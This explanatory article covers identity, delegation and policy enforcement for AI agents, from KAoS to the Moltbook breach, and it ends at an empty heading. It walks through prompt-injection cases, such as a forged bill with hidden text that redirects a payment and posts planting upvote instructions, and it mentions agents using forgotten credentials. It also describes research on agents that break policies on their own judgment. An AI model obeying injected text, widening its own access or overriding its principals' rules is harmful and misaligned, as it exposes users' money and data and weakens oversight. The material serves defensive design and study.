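# Authentication and policy-based governance of autonomous software agents

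## What it means for an agent to act for someone under rules

Software agents are programs that choose and carry out actions towards a goal. Many now read email, book travel, move money and change files on behalf of people and organisations. One way to control them is to link every agent to a known person or organisation and check each action against written rules before it takes effect. The rules are kept outside the agent's code so that whoever is responsible can change them without rewriting the program. Network administrators have managed equipment this way since the 1990s. The method has become newly important with agents that run on large language models, because nobody can list in advance everything such an agent will try to do.

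*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, describes the current kind of agent as a language model connected to tools, outside data, memory and a planning process. Such an agent works towards loosely specified goals without continuous human intervention. The model only produces text. To act, it produces a tool call, a structured request to run a function such as "pay this payee this amount", and ordinary software around the model runs the function.

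Suppose Nora asks a household agent to pay her 140-euro electricity bill. The agent can read her mailbox, where the bill is, and send requests to her bank. Nora is the principal, the person on whose authority the agent pays. The agent runs on an agent platform, a system on which many agents run, meet or use shared services. This platform hosts agents for thousands of households. The bank knows Nora but has no dealings with the platform.

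### Whose request is it?

Before it moves any money, the bank has to settle questions of authentication, authorization and delegation, which people tend to confuse in everyday speech. Authentication is checking that a party is who or what it says it is. Here, the bank checks that the request comes from Nora's agent and not from another program. Authorization is deciding whether that party may do a particular thing. The bank may recognise the agent and still refuse to let it close the account. Delegation means that Nora gives some of her authority to the agent, which keeps its own identity.

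*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats these as separate areas of work, along with logging. Much of the paper consists of open questions. One is how to handle authority that an agent exercises "on behalf of" somebody. Another is how to apply least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task needs, when nobody can fully predict what the task will require. The paper drew over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*), and the project has not yet produced its practical guide.

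Giving the agent Nora's banking password is the quickest way to get her bill paid, but the bank's log then can't show which of them paid it. In either case, the bank records that Nora paid 140 euros to the electricity company at 9:02. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard that extends the OAuth system for granting programs limited access, calls this impersonation and describes the agent as "indistinguishable" from the user within the rights it has received. Under delegation, the record names both Nora, as the person represented, and the agent, as the party that acted.

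If the bank records the agent's name as well as Nora's, it can check which of them made a payment that Nora disputes. It can also block the agent without locking Nora out, which it could not do if they shared a password. And it can give the agent a lower limit than Nora's, whereas a bank that sees only "Nora" has to apply her limit to everything. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) describes teams that cannot tell clearly whether an agent is acting under its own identity, its user's or a mix of both, and so cannot settle who is accountable.

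People share their passwords with agents anyway. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, calls this a common pattern, both at work and in private life. Replacing the password with an API key, a long secret string that a program presents to a service, does not solve the problem, since anyone who obtains the key can use it too. The post also says that consumer services are the harder case because a company can register its own staff's agents, but a bank has little control over what its customers run at home and may struggle to tell an agent from a human. Nora's bill is therefore a harder problem than the company deployments the NIST project plans to start with.

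### The intersection rule

Once the agent has its own identity, the bank can ask how much of Nora's authority it holds. The usual answer is that the agent may do only what the principal may do *and* what the principal has granted. Write *P* for the set of payments that Nora may make and *G* for the set that she has granted to the agent. The agent's effective authority is then the intersection of the two:

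*E* = *P* ∩ *G*

Suppose Nora may spend up to 5,000 euros in one payment, to anyone. She has authorized the agent to make payments of up to 200 euros to three payees: the electricity company, the water company and her landlord. The agent's limit for those three is the smaller of 5,000 and 200 euros, which is 200 euros, and its limit for anyone else is zero.

| Request by the agent | Could Nora do it? | Has she granted it? | Result |
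|---|---|---|---|
| 140 euros to the electricity company | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| 240 euros to the electricity company | Yes | No, too much | Refused |
| 140 euros to a roofer | Yes | No, not a named payee | Refused |
| 140 euros to the electricity company, after the bank freezes Nora's account | No | Yes | Refused |

A limit on each payment does not limit the total. An agent could pay the electricity company 200 euros 25 times, spending 5,000 euros, without breaking the rule. If Nora cares about the total, she has to add a monthly cap, and the bank has to keep a running total.

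The intersection rule also depends on the principal's permissions, which are easier to overlook than the grant. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file on a company's devices. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group tells it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. The intersection rule would block the deletion because the insider had no right to delete the logs.

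Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, state the rule formally and add a condition. The user must have authority over the resource and the delegation must cover it, but the agent must also have a live session in the context the resource belongs to, such as a particular project. Delegations can also carry conditions such as an expiry date, a location or the approval of several people. If Nora's grant runs to the end of March, then on 1 April *G* is empty, so the intersection is empty too, and nobody has to remember to withdraw the grant. The software company Red Hat, in *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026), applies the same rule when one agent passes work to another. The effective permissions are the intersection of the permissions of every party in the chain, so another agent can reduce them but never add to them.

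### From request to decision

Nora's grant is a small policy, a set of machine-readable rules about what agents may, may not and must do. A permission allows an action, such as paying the water company up to 200 euros. A prohibition forbids one, such as making payments between midnight and six in the morning. An obligation requires one, often because the agent was allowed to do something else. For example, Nora might require a receipt within a day of every payment.

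A system can check permissions and prohibitions when a request arrives, but obligations are harder to check because they concern what the agent does later. When the agent asks to pay at 9:02, the system can't know whether it will send the receipt, so it has to record the obligation and check again the next day. Rules can also conflict, as when one rule permits a payment but another prohibits it because the agent asks at three in the morning. Fuller policy languages therefore include meta-policies, which settle which of two conflicting rules prevails, and dispensations, which release an agent from an obligation in stated circumstances.

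Most designs split the checking between two components. An enforcement point intercepts the action, and a decision point evaluates it against the policy. In Nora's case, the agent reads the bill and produces a tool call to pay 140 euros to the electricity company. The enforcement point holds the call before it reaches the payment function and tells the decision point which agent is acting, for whom, which payee it wants to pay, how much, and when. The decision point looks up Nora's own authority, the authority she granted the agent, and any prohibitions. The payment is within both Nora's authority and the grant, and nothing forbids it, so the decision point returns a "permit" with a duty to send a receipt. The enforcement point then releases the call, the bank pays, and the log entry names both Nora and the agent.

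If the agent had asked to raise Nora's overdraft, the decision point would have found no rule on overdrafts. It would have refused the request under default deny, the convention of refusing anything that no rule permits. Nora therefore does not have to anticipate and forbid every bad thing an agent might do. Prohibitions are still useful, mainly for making exceptions to a broad permission, as the night-time rule does.

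The language model can produce any tool call with any justification, but the decision to allow it depends only on the rules and the facts of the request. This is the design's main attraction, and it holds only if every request is checked and the check cannot be bypassed. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a customer-support agent whose permissions the organisation checked only once, at start-up. An attacker who later took over one of its components could use that earlier approval to reach account functions that should have needed a fresh check. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may find forgotten credentials and use them to widen its access. If Nora's password is in an old email, the agent might use it to make a payment that bypasses the enforcement point in front of the payment function.

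### The confused deputy and the forged bill

An agent can also do harm with authority that is properly its own. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gave this problem its name and describes an example from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in its own directory and had permission to write files there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

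The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority tricks it into using that authority. In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Requiring both for every write would have protected the billing records, but it would also have stopped the compiler from writing its statistics, because the user had no right to write to that file either. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. Users could then pass on only the rights they already had. Nora's agent is an easier case in one respect, because it needs no authority beyond hers to pay her bills.

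In another respect it is much harder, because a language model takes its instructions in the same form as its data. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in what a model reads so that the model follows an outsider's instructions. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a model is an "inherently confusable deputy". A database can keep commands and data apart, but a model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far. David C thinks the flaw may never be fully fixed.

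Suppose a thief emails Nora a forged electricity bill. In white text on the white page, the thief has written that the company has changed banks and that the reader should pay 190 euros to a new account and forward the last three bank statements as confirmation. Nora cannot see the text, but the model reads it and may comply. Authentication does not prevent this, because the agent and Nora's grant are both genuine. If the payment goes through, the log will correctly record that her agent made it.

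How much the policy helps depends on how carefully somebody wrote it. If the list of payees contains account numbers, the transfer to the thief fails. If it contains only names, and the agent fills in the account number from the bill, the thief gets the 190 euros. A forged bill that gave the company's true account but overstated the amount would pass every check, because 190 euros is under the 200-euro limit. A payment rule also doesn't stop the agent from emailing out the bank statements. Microsoft points out that when an agent has several tools, each connection may look low-risk while the combination allows actions that nobody approved as a whole. Even so, the grant limits the damage, whereas a thief who controlled an agent with Nora's password could take 5,000 euros at a time.

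David C recommends safeguards of this kind, which constrain the system's actions without relying on a model, over attempts to filter out malicious text. The post also passes on a rule of thumb that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. This is sensible for most email. But if the rule were applied strictly to Nora's agent, the agent could not pay any bill that arrived by email, even a genuine one, because the electricity company has no right to move money out of her account. Authorization for the payment would have to come from somewhere other than the email, such as a standing list of account numbers or Nora herself.

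*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a common test of how well agents resist such attacks. It simulates office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. It has 97 legitimate tasks and 27 attacker's goals, paired within each setting to make 629 test cases. In one banking task, the agent must pay a bill from a file; one attacker's goal is to make the agent send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Ordinary code then inspects the simulated accounts and mailboxes. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal was met, and utility is the share of legitimate tasks completed. Both figures are necessary because an agent that refused everything would be perfectly safe but useless. In 17% of the cases, the tools the task requires are also enough to carry out the attack, so removing unneeded tools cannot stop it. Researchers still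 use the benchmark. *StepGuard* (2026) runs it alongside the newer AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and includes third-party instructions that the agent should follow, as Nora's agent should act on a genuine bill.

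## KAoS and Rei, early platforms that governed agents by policy

Researchers built systems of this kind long before anyone gave language models access to bank accounts. Around 2000, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, was funding projects in which agents from many builders shared a network. In a military coalition, for example, one country's planning agents might need reports from another country's sensors. No single organisation could vouch for all of the code or rewrite it. A buggy or malicious agent could do serious damage before anyone noticed, because agents ran without constant supervision.

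KAoS was a set of services for keeping software agents within rules. Its developers, at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, traced the first version to the mid-1990s, and DARPA and NASA funded much of the later work. In *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services* (2003), Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues contrasted KAoS policies with the norms other researchers were studying. An agent deliberates before adopting a norm, which is backed by rewards and sanctions. A KAoS policy applied to an agent whether or not the agent consented to it or had any record of it. Administrators could change the policy while agents were running, and where possible it stopped harmful actions before they happened.

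### From a rule to a blocked action

An administrator began by sorting agents into domains, which could be anything from a national headquarters to a temporary team. Domains could sit inside other domains or span several computers, and an agent could belong to more than one. A rule for a domain covered all its members, including those that joined later. Each domain also had a default for actions that no rule mentioned. The developers called a domain that forbade such actions a "tyranny" and one that allowed them a "democracy". If an agent belonged to one of each, the default of the higher-priority domain applied.

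KAoS also had to identify each agent. *KAoS Policy Management for Semantic Web Services* (Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) describes a version for grid computing, in which organisations share computers over a network. To join a domain, a program presented an X.509 certificate, a digital document that ties a name to a cryptographic key. Once the grid software had verified the certificate, KAoS registered the program. When the program later asked to use a service and the policy allowed it, KAoS issued a short-lived certificate listing the permitted actions. The service then allowed only actions that were both listed in the certificate and within the rights its owner had given KAoS, so KAoS could not grant more authority than it had. However, KAoS could not revoke a certificate, so a stricter policy took effect only when the old certificate expired.

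The developers wrote policies in an ontology language, at first DAML and later its successor OWL. An ontology is a formal vocabulary of classes and the relations between them. It might define sending an encrypted message as a kind of communication, for example. A policy applied to a class of actions, described by who performs them, what they do and to whom. A ban on "communication" therefore covered every kind of communication in the vocabulary, including kinds added later. Each policy also had a type, a priority number, the time of its last update and the place where KAoS should enforce it. Even a simple rule took a page of markup, so the developers built a graphical tool that wrote it for the administrator.

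KAoS had four types of policy: positive authorizations (permissions), negative authorizations (prohibitions), positive obligations (duties) and negative obligations (dispensations). If Nora's agent had run on KAoS, her demand for a receipt after every payment would have been a positive obligation, and an exemption for payments under five euros would have been a negative obligation.

KAoS looked for conflicts when an administrator added or changed a policy, before they could affect any agent. Two policies conflicted if one permitted what the other forbade, or if one required what the other waived or forbade. An automatic theorem prover checked whether the classes of action they covered overlapped. In a conflict, the policy with the higher priority number took precedence, and a more recent update also counted in a policy's favour. If these rules did not resolve the conflict, KAoS prompted the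 administrator to decide.

### A conflict between two policies

Bradshaw and colleagues give an example from the Coalition Agents Experiment, a simulated military operation among fictional countries. One country, Arabello, has just joined the coalition, and its headquarters forbids all its agents to communicate with anyone outside Arabello. Its administrators also want one agent, Arabello-Intel, to send coalition members reports on enemy submarines. They write a policy that permits these reports and give it a higher priority than the ban, because the two policies conflict.

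KAoS did not delete the losing policy. It cut out of the ban exactly the part that the permission covered, a step that the developers called harmonization. Write the ban as a set of combinations *A*₁ × *A*₂ × … × *A*ₙ, with one factor for the sender, one for the action, one for the recipient and so on, and write the permission as *B*₁ × *B*₂ × … × *B*ₙ. What remains of the ban is the union of *n* pieces, of which the *k*-th is

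*S*ₖ = (*A*₁ ∩ *B*₁) × … × (*A*ₖ₋₁ ∩ *B*ₖ₋₁) × (*A*ₖ \ *B*ₖ) × *A*ₖ₊₁ × … × *A*ₙ

Here *A*ₖ \ *B*ₖ means whatever is in *A*ₖ but not in *B*ₖ. Each piece matches the permission on every factor before the *k*-th and falls outside it on the *k*-th. The pieces don't overlap, and together they contain everything that should stay forbidden.

To see this with invented numbers, suppose Arabello has 10 agents and there are 20 agents outside it, 5 of them in the coalition. Messages are either submarine reports or something else. The ban then covers 10 × 20 × 2 = 400 combinations of sender, recipient and content. The permission covers 1 × 5 × 1 = 5. KAoS replaces the ban with three narrower ones:

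| Sender | Recipient | Content | Combinations still forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 9 agents other than Arabello-Intel | Any of the 20 outsiders | Anything | 360 |
| Arabello-Intel | The 15 outsiders not in the coalition | Anything | 30 |
| Arabello-Intel | The 5 coalition agents | Anything except submarine reports | 5 |

That leaves 395 forbidden combinations, the original 400 minus the 5 that the permission allows. Both policies concern the same action, communication, so the piece for that factor is empty and KAoS drops it. The administrator then approves the result. KAoS keeps a pointer to the original ban in case somebody later withdraws the permission.

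The priority numbers determine the result. If the administrators had given the ban the higher priority, KAoS would have trimmed the permission to nothing instead, because the ban covers all five combinations. The theorem prover could make the rules consistent, but it couldn't determine which rule Arabello wanted to take precedence.

### Guards, enforcers and the limits of compulsion

After resolving conflicts, KAoS sent each policy to the guards it concerned. A guard was the local decision point for the agents in one computing environment. It worked with enforcement points called enforcers, which programmers wrote for particular kinds of action. When Arabello-Intel tried to send a message, the enforcer intercepted it, described the sender, recipient and content, and queried the locally stored policies. It then released or blocked the message. *KAoS Policy and Domain Services* (Uszok, Bradshaw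 and colleagues, 2003) pointed out that local checks were fast and would continue if the network connection failed. However, a guard without a connection would go on applying old rules, including permissions that had since been withdrawn.

When an enforcer could not see some detail of an action, such as the recipient of a message, KAoS assumed that the recipient fell under any relevant ban and outside any relevant permission, so missing information never helped an agent. The administrator's tool also listed only actions that had an enforcer, so administrators could not put a rule in force that nothing could carry out.

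How much cooperation KAoS needed from an agent depended on where the enforcer was located. The strongest enforcers were part of the environment that ran the agent's code, such as the operating system or a Java virtual machine. They applied to every program in that environment, however it was written, and one such environment could also limit an agent's use of processor time, disk and network. On DARPA's agent grid, by contrast, builders had to change one reference in their code to bring an agent under KAoS. Agents without this change typically got very limited permissions, which encouraged builders to make it but did not force them to.

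Obligations were even harder to enforce, because an enforcer cannot block a failure to act. If an agent had to report its status every five minutes, KAoS could watch for the report and, if none came, reduce the agent's permissions or publish the lapse to a reputation service. Alternatively, a component called an enabler could query the agent's status and file the report itself. These were still plans in early 2003, when Uszok and colleagues wrote that KAoS could represent obligations and find conflicts between them but enforced only authorizations. By the 2004 article, it supported simple obligations.

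### Rei and Ponder

Rei and Ponder were two well-known contemporaries of KAoS. Lalana Kagal and colleagues developed Rei for pervasive computing, in which many small devices and services interact without prior arrangement. Researchers at Imperial College London developed Ponder for managing networks and distributed systems. *Semantic Web Languages for Policy Representation and Reasoning*, by Tonti, Bradshaw and colleagues, compared the three in 2003 by writing the same rule in each. The rule allowed professors' agents to send encrypted final grades to their students once the director of the institute had approved.

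KAoS expressed the rule as a class of encrypted communications with restrictions on sender, recipient and approval. Rei expressed it in a few lines in the style of Prolog, a logic programming language, which gave professors a right to perform the action under listed conditions. Ponder's version was easy to read, but its author had to know the names of the communication channel and the function that sends data through it. A Ponder rule was therefore closer to working software and further from how an administrator would state it.

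| | KAoS | Rei | Ponder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Ontology language, written through a graphical tool | Prolog-like rules, with an ontology | Its own language, tied to named objects and functions |
| Reasoning | Theorem prover | Prolog engine | Translation into a logic of events |
| Conflicts | Found when an administrator adds a policy; the losing policy is rewritten | Found by the engine; meta-policies set which rule prevails | Found by a prototype tool |
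| Enforcement | Guards, plus an enforcer for each kind of action | None | Interfaces for enforcement components, which users had to implement |

Rei went furthest in letting agents pass rules to one another. Agents could delegate, request or revoke rights by sending messages, without a central administrator. But Rei's engine only determined whether an action was permitted and left enforcement to the program that queried it. If an agent had no right to send a grade, the grade would still go out unless that program stopped it. Tonti and colleagues regard this as one of Rei's main drawbacks in practice, since it gave little or no protection from a malicious agent. AgenticRei, a system for language-model agents, has since reused Rei's constructs. A weakness of Ponder was that it compiled policies into Java code, so nobody could change them while the system was running.

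The comparison favours ontology languages, and five of its six authors also worked on KAoS. Tonti and colleagues compared the systems' designs but did not time the systems, ask administrators to write rules in them or test them against hostile agents. They liked the abstraction of ontology languages but concede that the more general a rule was, the more work a programmer had to do to connect it to real software.

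### What the demonstrations showed

The most detailed KAoS demonstration was a search-and-rescue scenario. An airman had come down in the Red Sea between four fictional countries, and a coordinator needed to find a helicopter or boat and a hospital that could treat the injuries. A planning program drafted a rescue plan and submitted it to KAoS. The policies required somebody to notify the coalition commander once the airman was safe, so KAoS added that step. The coalition also prohibited helicopters from one country, Gao, from carrying injured airmen, so an enforcer removed them from the search results. Uszok and colleagues note that the partners might not want Gao to learn of this rule, which is one reason to keep it out of the shared directory of services.

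Actions in a plan that KAoS had checked could still need another check when they were requested. A step in a plan describes a class of actions, such as "fly the airman to hospital", and a policy may cover only part of that class. In that case, KAoS could conclude only that the step was *possibly* authorized, and an enforcer had to decide whether to allow the actual request when it arrived.

The published figures cover speed and scale. In 2003, resolving policy conflicts took a fraction of a second on a 1.2-gigahertz Pentium III, although loading each new policy into the theorem prover took about ten times as long. By 2004, a guard answered an enforcer's query in under a millisecond on average. In UltraLog, a DARPA project on military logistics, KAoS handled more than a thousand agents and hundreds of policies on a dozen or more platforms, and policy changes reached them within seconds. These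 results are good evidence that checking every action was practical, even on the hardware of the time.

There is no comparable evidence that the checks kept agents safe. None of these KAoS papers reports how many forbidden actions got past the enforcers, how often a policy blocked legitimate work, or how often administrators wrote the wrong rule. AgentDojo reports corresponding measures for language-model agents, attack success rate and utility. The rescue scenario, a demonstration by KAoS's own developers and their partners, showed that the components worked together but did not show how they would hold up against an adversary.

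The developers acknowledged that OWL could not compare one part of an action with another, so they could not write a policy that the results of a calculation may go only to whoever supplied the data. They were adding a rule language for this. They also acknowledged weaknesses in expressing time and the relation between small actions and the larger action they add up to. Expressing that relation is still a problem for agents with several tools, such as Nora's.

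### Should an agent be able to break a rule?

KAoS's developers wanted to make violations impossible wherever they could. In *APIA*, Meyer and Inclezan (2021) see a drawback to this approach, because a planning agent that treats forbidden actions as impossible obeys blindly, even when obedience does harm. An agent that isn't told about the policy ignores it. Their alternative is an agent that knows the policy and compares plans by how well they comply with it. A plan is strongly compliant if the policy permits every action in it, weakly compliant if the policy forbids none of the actions but doesn't cover some of them, and non-compliant if the policy forbids any.

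The agent's controller chooses how strictly it follows the policy. In "paranoid" mode, the agent accepts only strongly compliant plans, which amounts to default deny. In "subordinate" mode, it also accepts plans the policy doesn't address. In "best effort" mode, it picks the most compliant plan available but will break a rule if it can't reach the goal otherwise. In "utilitarian" mode, it ignores the policy. A separate setting covers duties, so a controller can, for instance, let the agent omit a required action but not perform one it must refrain from.

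In one example, an agent called Alice sets out through a series of rooms to greet Bob. The policy permits greeting Bob if he is free, or if he is busy and Alice has knocked first. Halfway there, Alice observes that Bob is busy. Her original plan did not include knocking, so the policy no longer covers it. In both paranoid and best-effort modes, Alice makes a new plan that includes a knock. If Bob is Alice's supervisor and the policy forbids interrupting a busy supervisor, the paranoid agent waits until Bob is free, while the best-effort agent greets him anyway.

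Breaking a rule matters more in the scenario in *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022). A vaccination centre has thawed a dose that will soon spoil. The rules forbid giving it to the physician's close relatives, but a relative may be the only person available. In that case, a system that blocked every forbidden injection would waste the dose. An agent working for the physician might conclude that using the dose is better than wasting it, and prepare a defence in case the centre imposes a sanction. Agents for patients can also ask for exceptions, and the agent in charge of eligibility can grant them or change the rule.

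The case for prevention is that all this reasoning happens inside the agent, so the builder of a malicious agent can leave it out. Sanctions deter only an agent that takes penalties into account, and they fail if its owner can abandon its identity and register again under a new name. An agent also cannot weigh a rule that its makers have never seen, such as the coalition's secret ban on Gaoan helicopters. In a language-model agent, an injected instruction that changes what the model decides to do can also change what it decides about the rules. Neither work tests its approach on hostile agents. Meyer and Inclezan implemented theirs and illustrate it with scenarios like Alice's, while the vaccination centre is a thought experiment.

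In Kampik and colleagues' design, the system enforces policies on the freezer and the robotic arm that fetches the doses, while the agents have norms that they may break. The freezer can refuse to release a dose to an unauthorised agent, but the physician's agent has some discretion over a dose that it has properly received. This division seems right because prevention suits actions that are hard to undo and that an enforcement point can recognise, such as a transfer from Nora's account to an unknown payee. Discretion and later review suit cases that the people who wrote the rules could not foresee, provided that somebody can identify the agent afterwards.

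### Can anyone oblige an autonomous component?

Mark Burgess, a physicist and computer scientist, has a more basic objection to governing agents by obligation. Burgess wrote CFEngine, a program that has configured computers in data centres since 1993, and proposed promise theory in 2004 to explain how it worked. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) restates the theory with today's AI agents in mind. The theory's central principle is "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself."

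A promise in this sense declares what an agent intends to do but doesn't guarantee that the agent will do it. Cooperation requires one agent to offer something and another to accept it. If the offer is *b*₁ and the acceptance is *b*₂, only the overlap *b*₁ ∩ *b*₂ can pass between them. For example, if the electricity company offers bills by post or email and Nora's agent accepts only email, only emailed bills get through. Burgess calls an attempt to force acceptance an imposition and compares it to throwing a ball to someone without arranging it first. The receiver may not notice the ball and has no particular reason to catch it.

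On this view, an obligation that an administrator writes for somebody else's agent is only an imposition. *Quantitative Promise Theory* (2026) assumes that an autonomous agent either decides for itself or can veto suggestions from outside. Bergstra and Burgess (2008), in *A static Theory of Promises*, observe that even soldiers can refuse orders. They recommend modelling every part of a system as if its cooperation were voluntary, because this makes the designer write down what each part has promised to do. Burgess cites CFEngine's worldwide use as proof that autonomous agents can maintain a policy on a large scale. But owners install CFEngine on their own machines, so its success is weak evidence that a policy could be maintained among strangers' agents on a shared network.

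The objection is much weaker against prohibitions than against obligations. KAoS could stop Arabello-Intel's message without Arabello-Intel's agreement, because the enforcer controlled the channel. Promise theory can describe this quite well through Burgess's "Downstream Principle", which holds that the receiving party has the final decision over the outcome. A bank uses that power when it refuses a payment. In these terms, the bank promises to execute only authorized payments and needs no promise from Nora's agent.

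KAoS's design supports Burgess's objection to obligations. Its enforcers could not make an agent report every five minutes. They could only watch, punish or do the job themselves. Obligations can still be useful for writing down what should happen and noticing when it hasn't. *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals* (2014), a later work in the same tradition, concedes that the objection rests on a debatable conception of obligation, and proposes treating some obligations as bundles of promises. Nora's receipt rule could become such a bundle. The agent's builder would promise that the agent will send receipts, the platform would promise to check for them each day, and the bank would promise to suspend the agent if the platform reports that one is missing.

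## Moltbook, an agent platform without verified owners

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Matt Schlicht opened on 28 January 2026, let almost any program register, whereas KAoS registered a program only after the grid software had verified its certificate. Moltbook resembled Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic boards called submolts. People could read it but were not supposed to post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) counts more than 150,000 registered agents within three days. Some agents debated whether they were conscious and some founded a parody religion about crustaceans, and screenshots of both spread quickly.

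Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that can give a language model access to its owner's files, email and online accounts. An OpenClaw agent typically started up every four hours or more, read new posts and decided whether to write something. Its owner set its character and instructions in text files. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that these files stayed on the owner's side. Moltbook had no access to them, only to the requests it received.

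### What an API key proved

Moltbook issued each new agent an API key, which the agent sent with every request. A person claimed the agent by posting from an X (formerly Twitter) account, and the account's name appeared on the agent's profile. The AI Safety Newsletter described this as a "cryptographic verification process" for AI agents.

The key showed only that the sender had a string of characters that Moltbook had once issued. The claim showed that someone in control of an X account had once vouched for the agent. Nora's bank knows who she is, but Moltbook had only the name of an X account. It also could not tell whether a request came from the agent that had registered or from someone who had copied its key.

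Sources disagree on whether Moltbook required every agent to have an owner. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a person as optional, while *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) describes it as compulsory. Probably a program could register without an owner but seldom posted without one. In June, Moltbook's home page listed about 2.9 million registered agents and only about 207,000 "human-verified" ones. In Lai and colleagues' data, which come from posts and comments up to mid-June, 97% of agents had an X account attached.

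### What Wiz found

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how researchers at the cloud security company browsed the site as ordinary visitors and, within minutes, found the address of Moltbook's database and a key to it in the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. Supabase, the service that ran the database, intends this kind of key to be public. To protect the data, it relies on row-level security, a set of rules about which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules. When the researchers requested three agents' names and API keys, the database returned them as it would for an administrator.

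They then queried tables that did not exist and got error messages containing the names of tables that did. In all, they found about 4.75 million exposed records, including API keys for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of the conversations contained working credentials for other companies' services. They could also edit any post, which they proved by changing the title of a live one.

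Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. The first repair, less than two hours later, protected the agents' keys but left the posts open to editing. Three more rounds of repairs closed the remaining holes by 01:00. The site also went offline for about 44 hours, and Moltbook reset every agent's key. Schlicht had said publicly that an AI wrote all the code. Wiz traces the whole breach to a single database setting.

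The ability to edit posts was probably more dangerous than the leak, because agents read the posts and might act on them. Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, notes that many of these agents had access to their owners' passwords and files. An intruder could have added a prompt injection to a popular post, and the post would still have appeared under the original agent's name.

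The database listed only about 17,000 human owners for 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Wiz concludes that the network was largely people "operating fleets of bots". The average may overstate the size of those fleets because it includes every registered account, and one person with a simple loop could create millions of accounts that never did anything. Li found that only 55,932 agents posted or commented in the first fourteen days. It is safer to conclude that the number of registered agents was a poor measure of how many were active.

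### The open database and the copied keys

Moltbook had four separate weaknesses, and neither authentication nor policy would have dealt with all of them.

| Weakness | Stronger authentication | A policy checked on each action |
|---|---|---|
| Database open to any visitor | Would not have helped | Would have prevented it |
| Keys that worked for anyone who held them | Would have prevented most of the harm | Could have limited the harm |
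| No limit on agents per owner | Needed to tell owners apart | Needed to set the limit |
| No way to tell an agent from a person with a script | Would not have helped | Would not have helped |

The open database was a failure of authorization. Row-level security would have acted as an enforcement point inside the database, refusing any request that no rule permitted. Without it, a visitor could have read the owners' email addresses even if Moltbook had checked every owner's passport. Those checks could have made the leak worse, because the database might then have held passport details too.

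Moltbook could have had each agent sign its requests with a private cryptographic key kept on its owner's computer. Moltbook would then have stored only the matching public key, which can check a signature but not produce one. A simpler option was to store only a hash of each API key, as well-run websites do with passwords. Either method would have stopped someone who read the database from posting as any of the 1.5 million agents, though neither would have stopped an intruder from editing posts in the database directly. A short-lived credential that binds an agent to a particular user would have limited how long a stolen copy was useful. Resetting the keys shut out anyone who had copied the old ones, but the new keys could be misused in the same way if they were stolen.

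### A quota needs an owner to count against

Some of the worst abuse did not require stolen keys. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that on 31 January an account called Hackerclaw published 4,999 nearly identical posts in one minute. Hackerclaw and a similarly named account, probably run by the same operator, also published 1,884 posts containing a hidden instruction for other agents to upvote and follow. On 5 February, two days after the site restarted with new keys, four accounts flooded it with comments. Li attributes 32% of all comments in the early data to those four. When several of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li takes this as a sign of one operator, although the four accounts' wording was more varied than that of ordinary accounts.

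These accounts could authenticate, but Moltbook had no rule about how much they could do. One agent in Lai and colleagues' study later mentioned a limit of one post every 30 minutes. At that rate, Hackerclaw would have needed 104 days to publish its 4,999 posts. But an operator with 4,999 accounts could still have published them in a minute, so a limit on each agent is of little use without a limit on each owner.

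A limit on each owner works only if the platform can recognise the same person behind different accounts. X accounts are a poor way to do this, because one person can open several. Requiring a payment card or an identity document would make it harder for one person to pose as several owners, but it would also mean giving sensitive data to a platform that had just exposed its users' email addresses, and it would end anonymity for owners who had done nothing wrong.

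Setting the limit also takes some judgment, since a busy agent isn't necessarily abusive. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes eudaemon_0, an apparently automated agent that wrote mostly about how agents could trust one another. It made 6,224 comments in eleven days, or about 566 a day. The busiest of the four flooding accounts made 46,074, nearly all of them on one day. A cap of 1,000 comments a day would have stopped about 98% of that flood without affecting eudaemon_0 on an average day.

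Slower manipulation is harder to catch. Tran (2026) warns in *Lessons from Moltbook* that one operator can run many agents that repeat and endorse the same claim until it looks like a consensus. Each agent could stay well within its quota. Moltbook could have counted votes by owner instead of by agent, but that would again have required knowing who owned each agent.

### Did an AI write the post?

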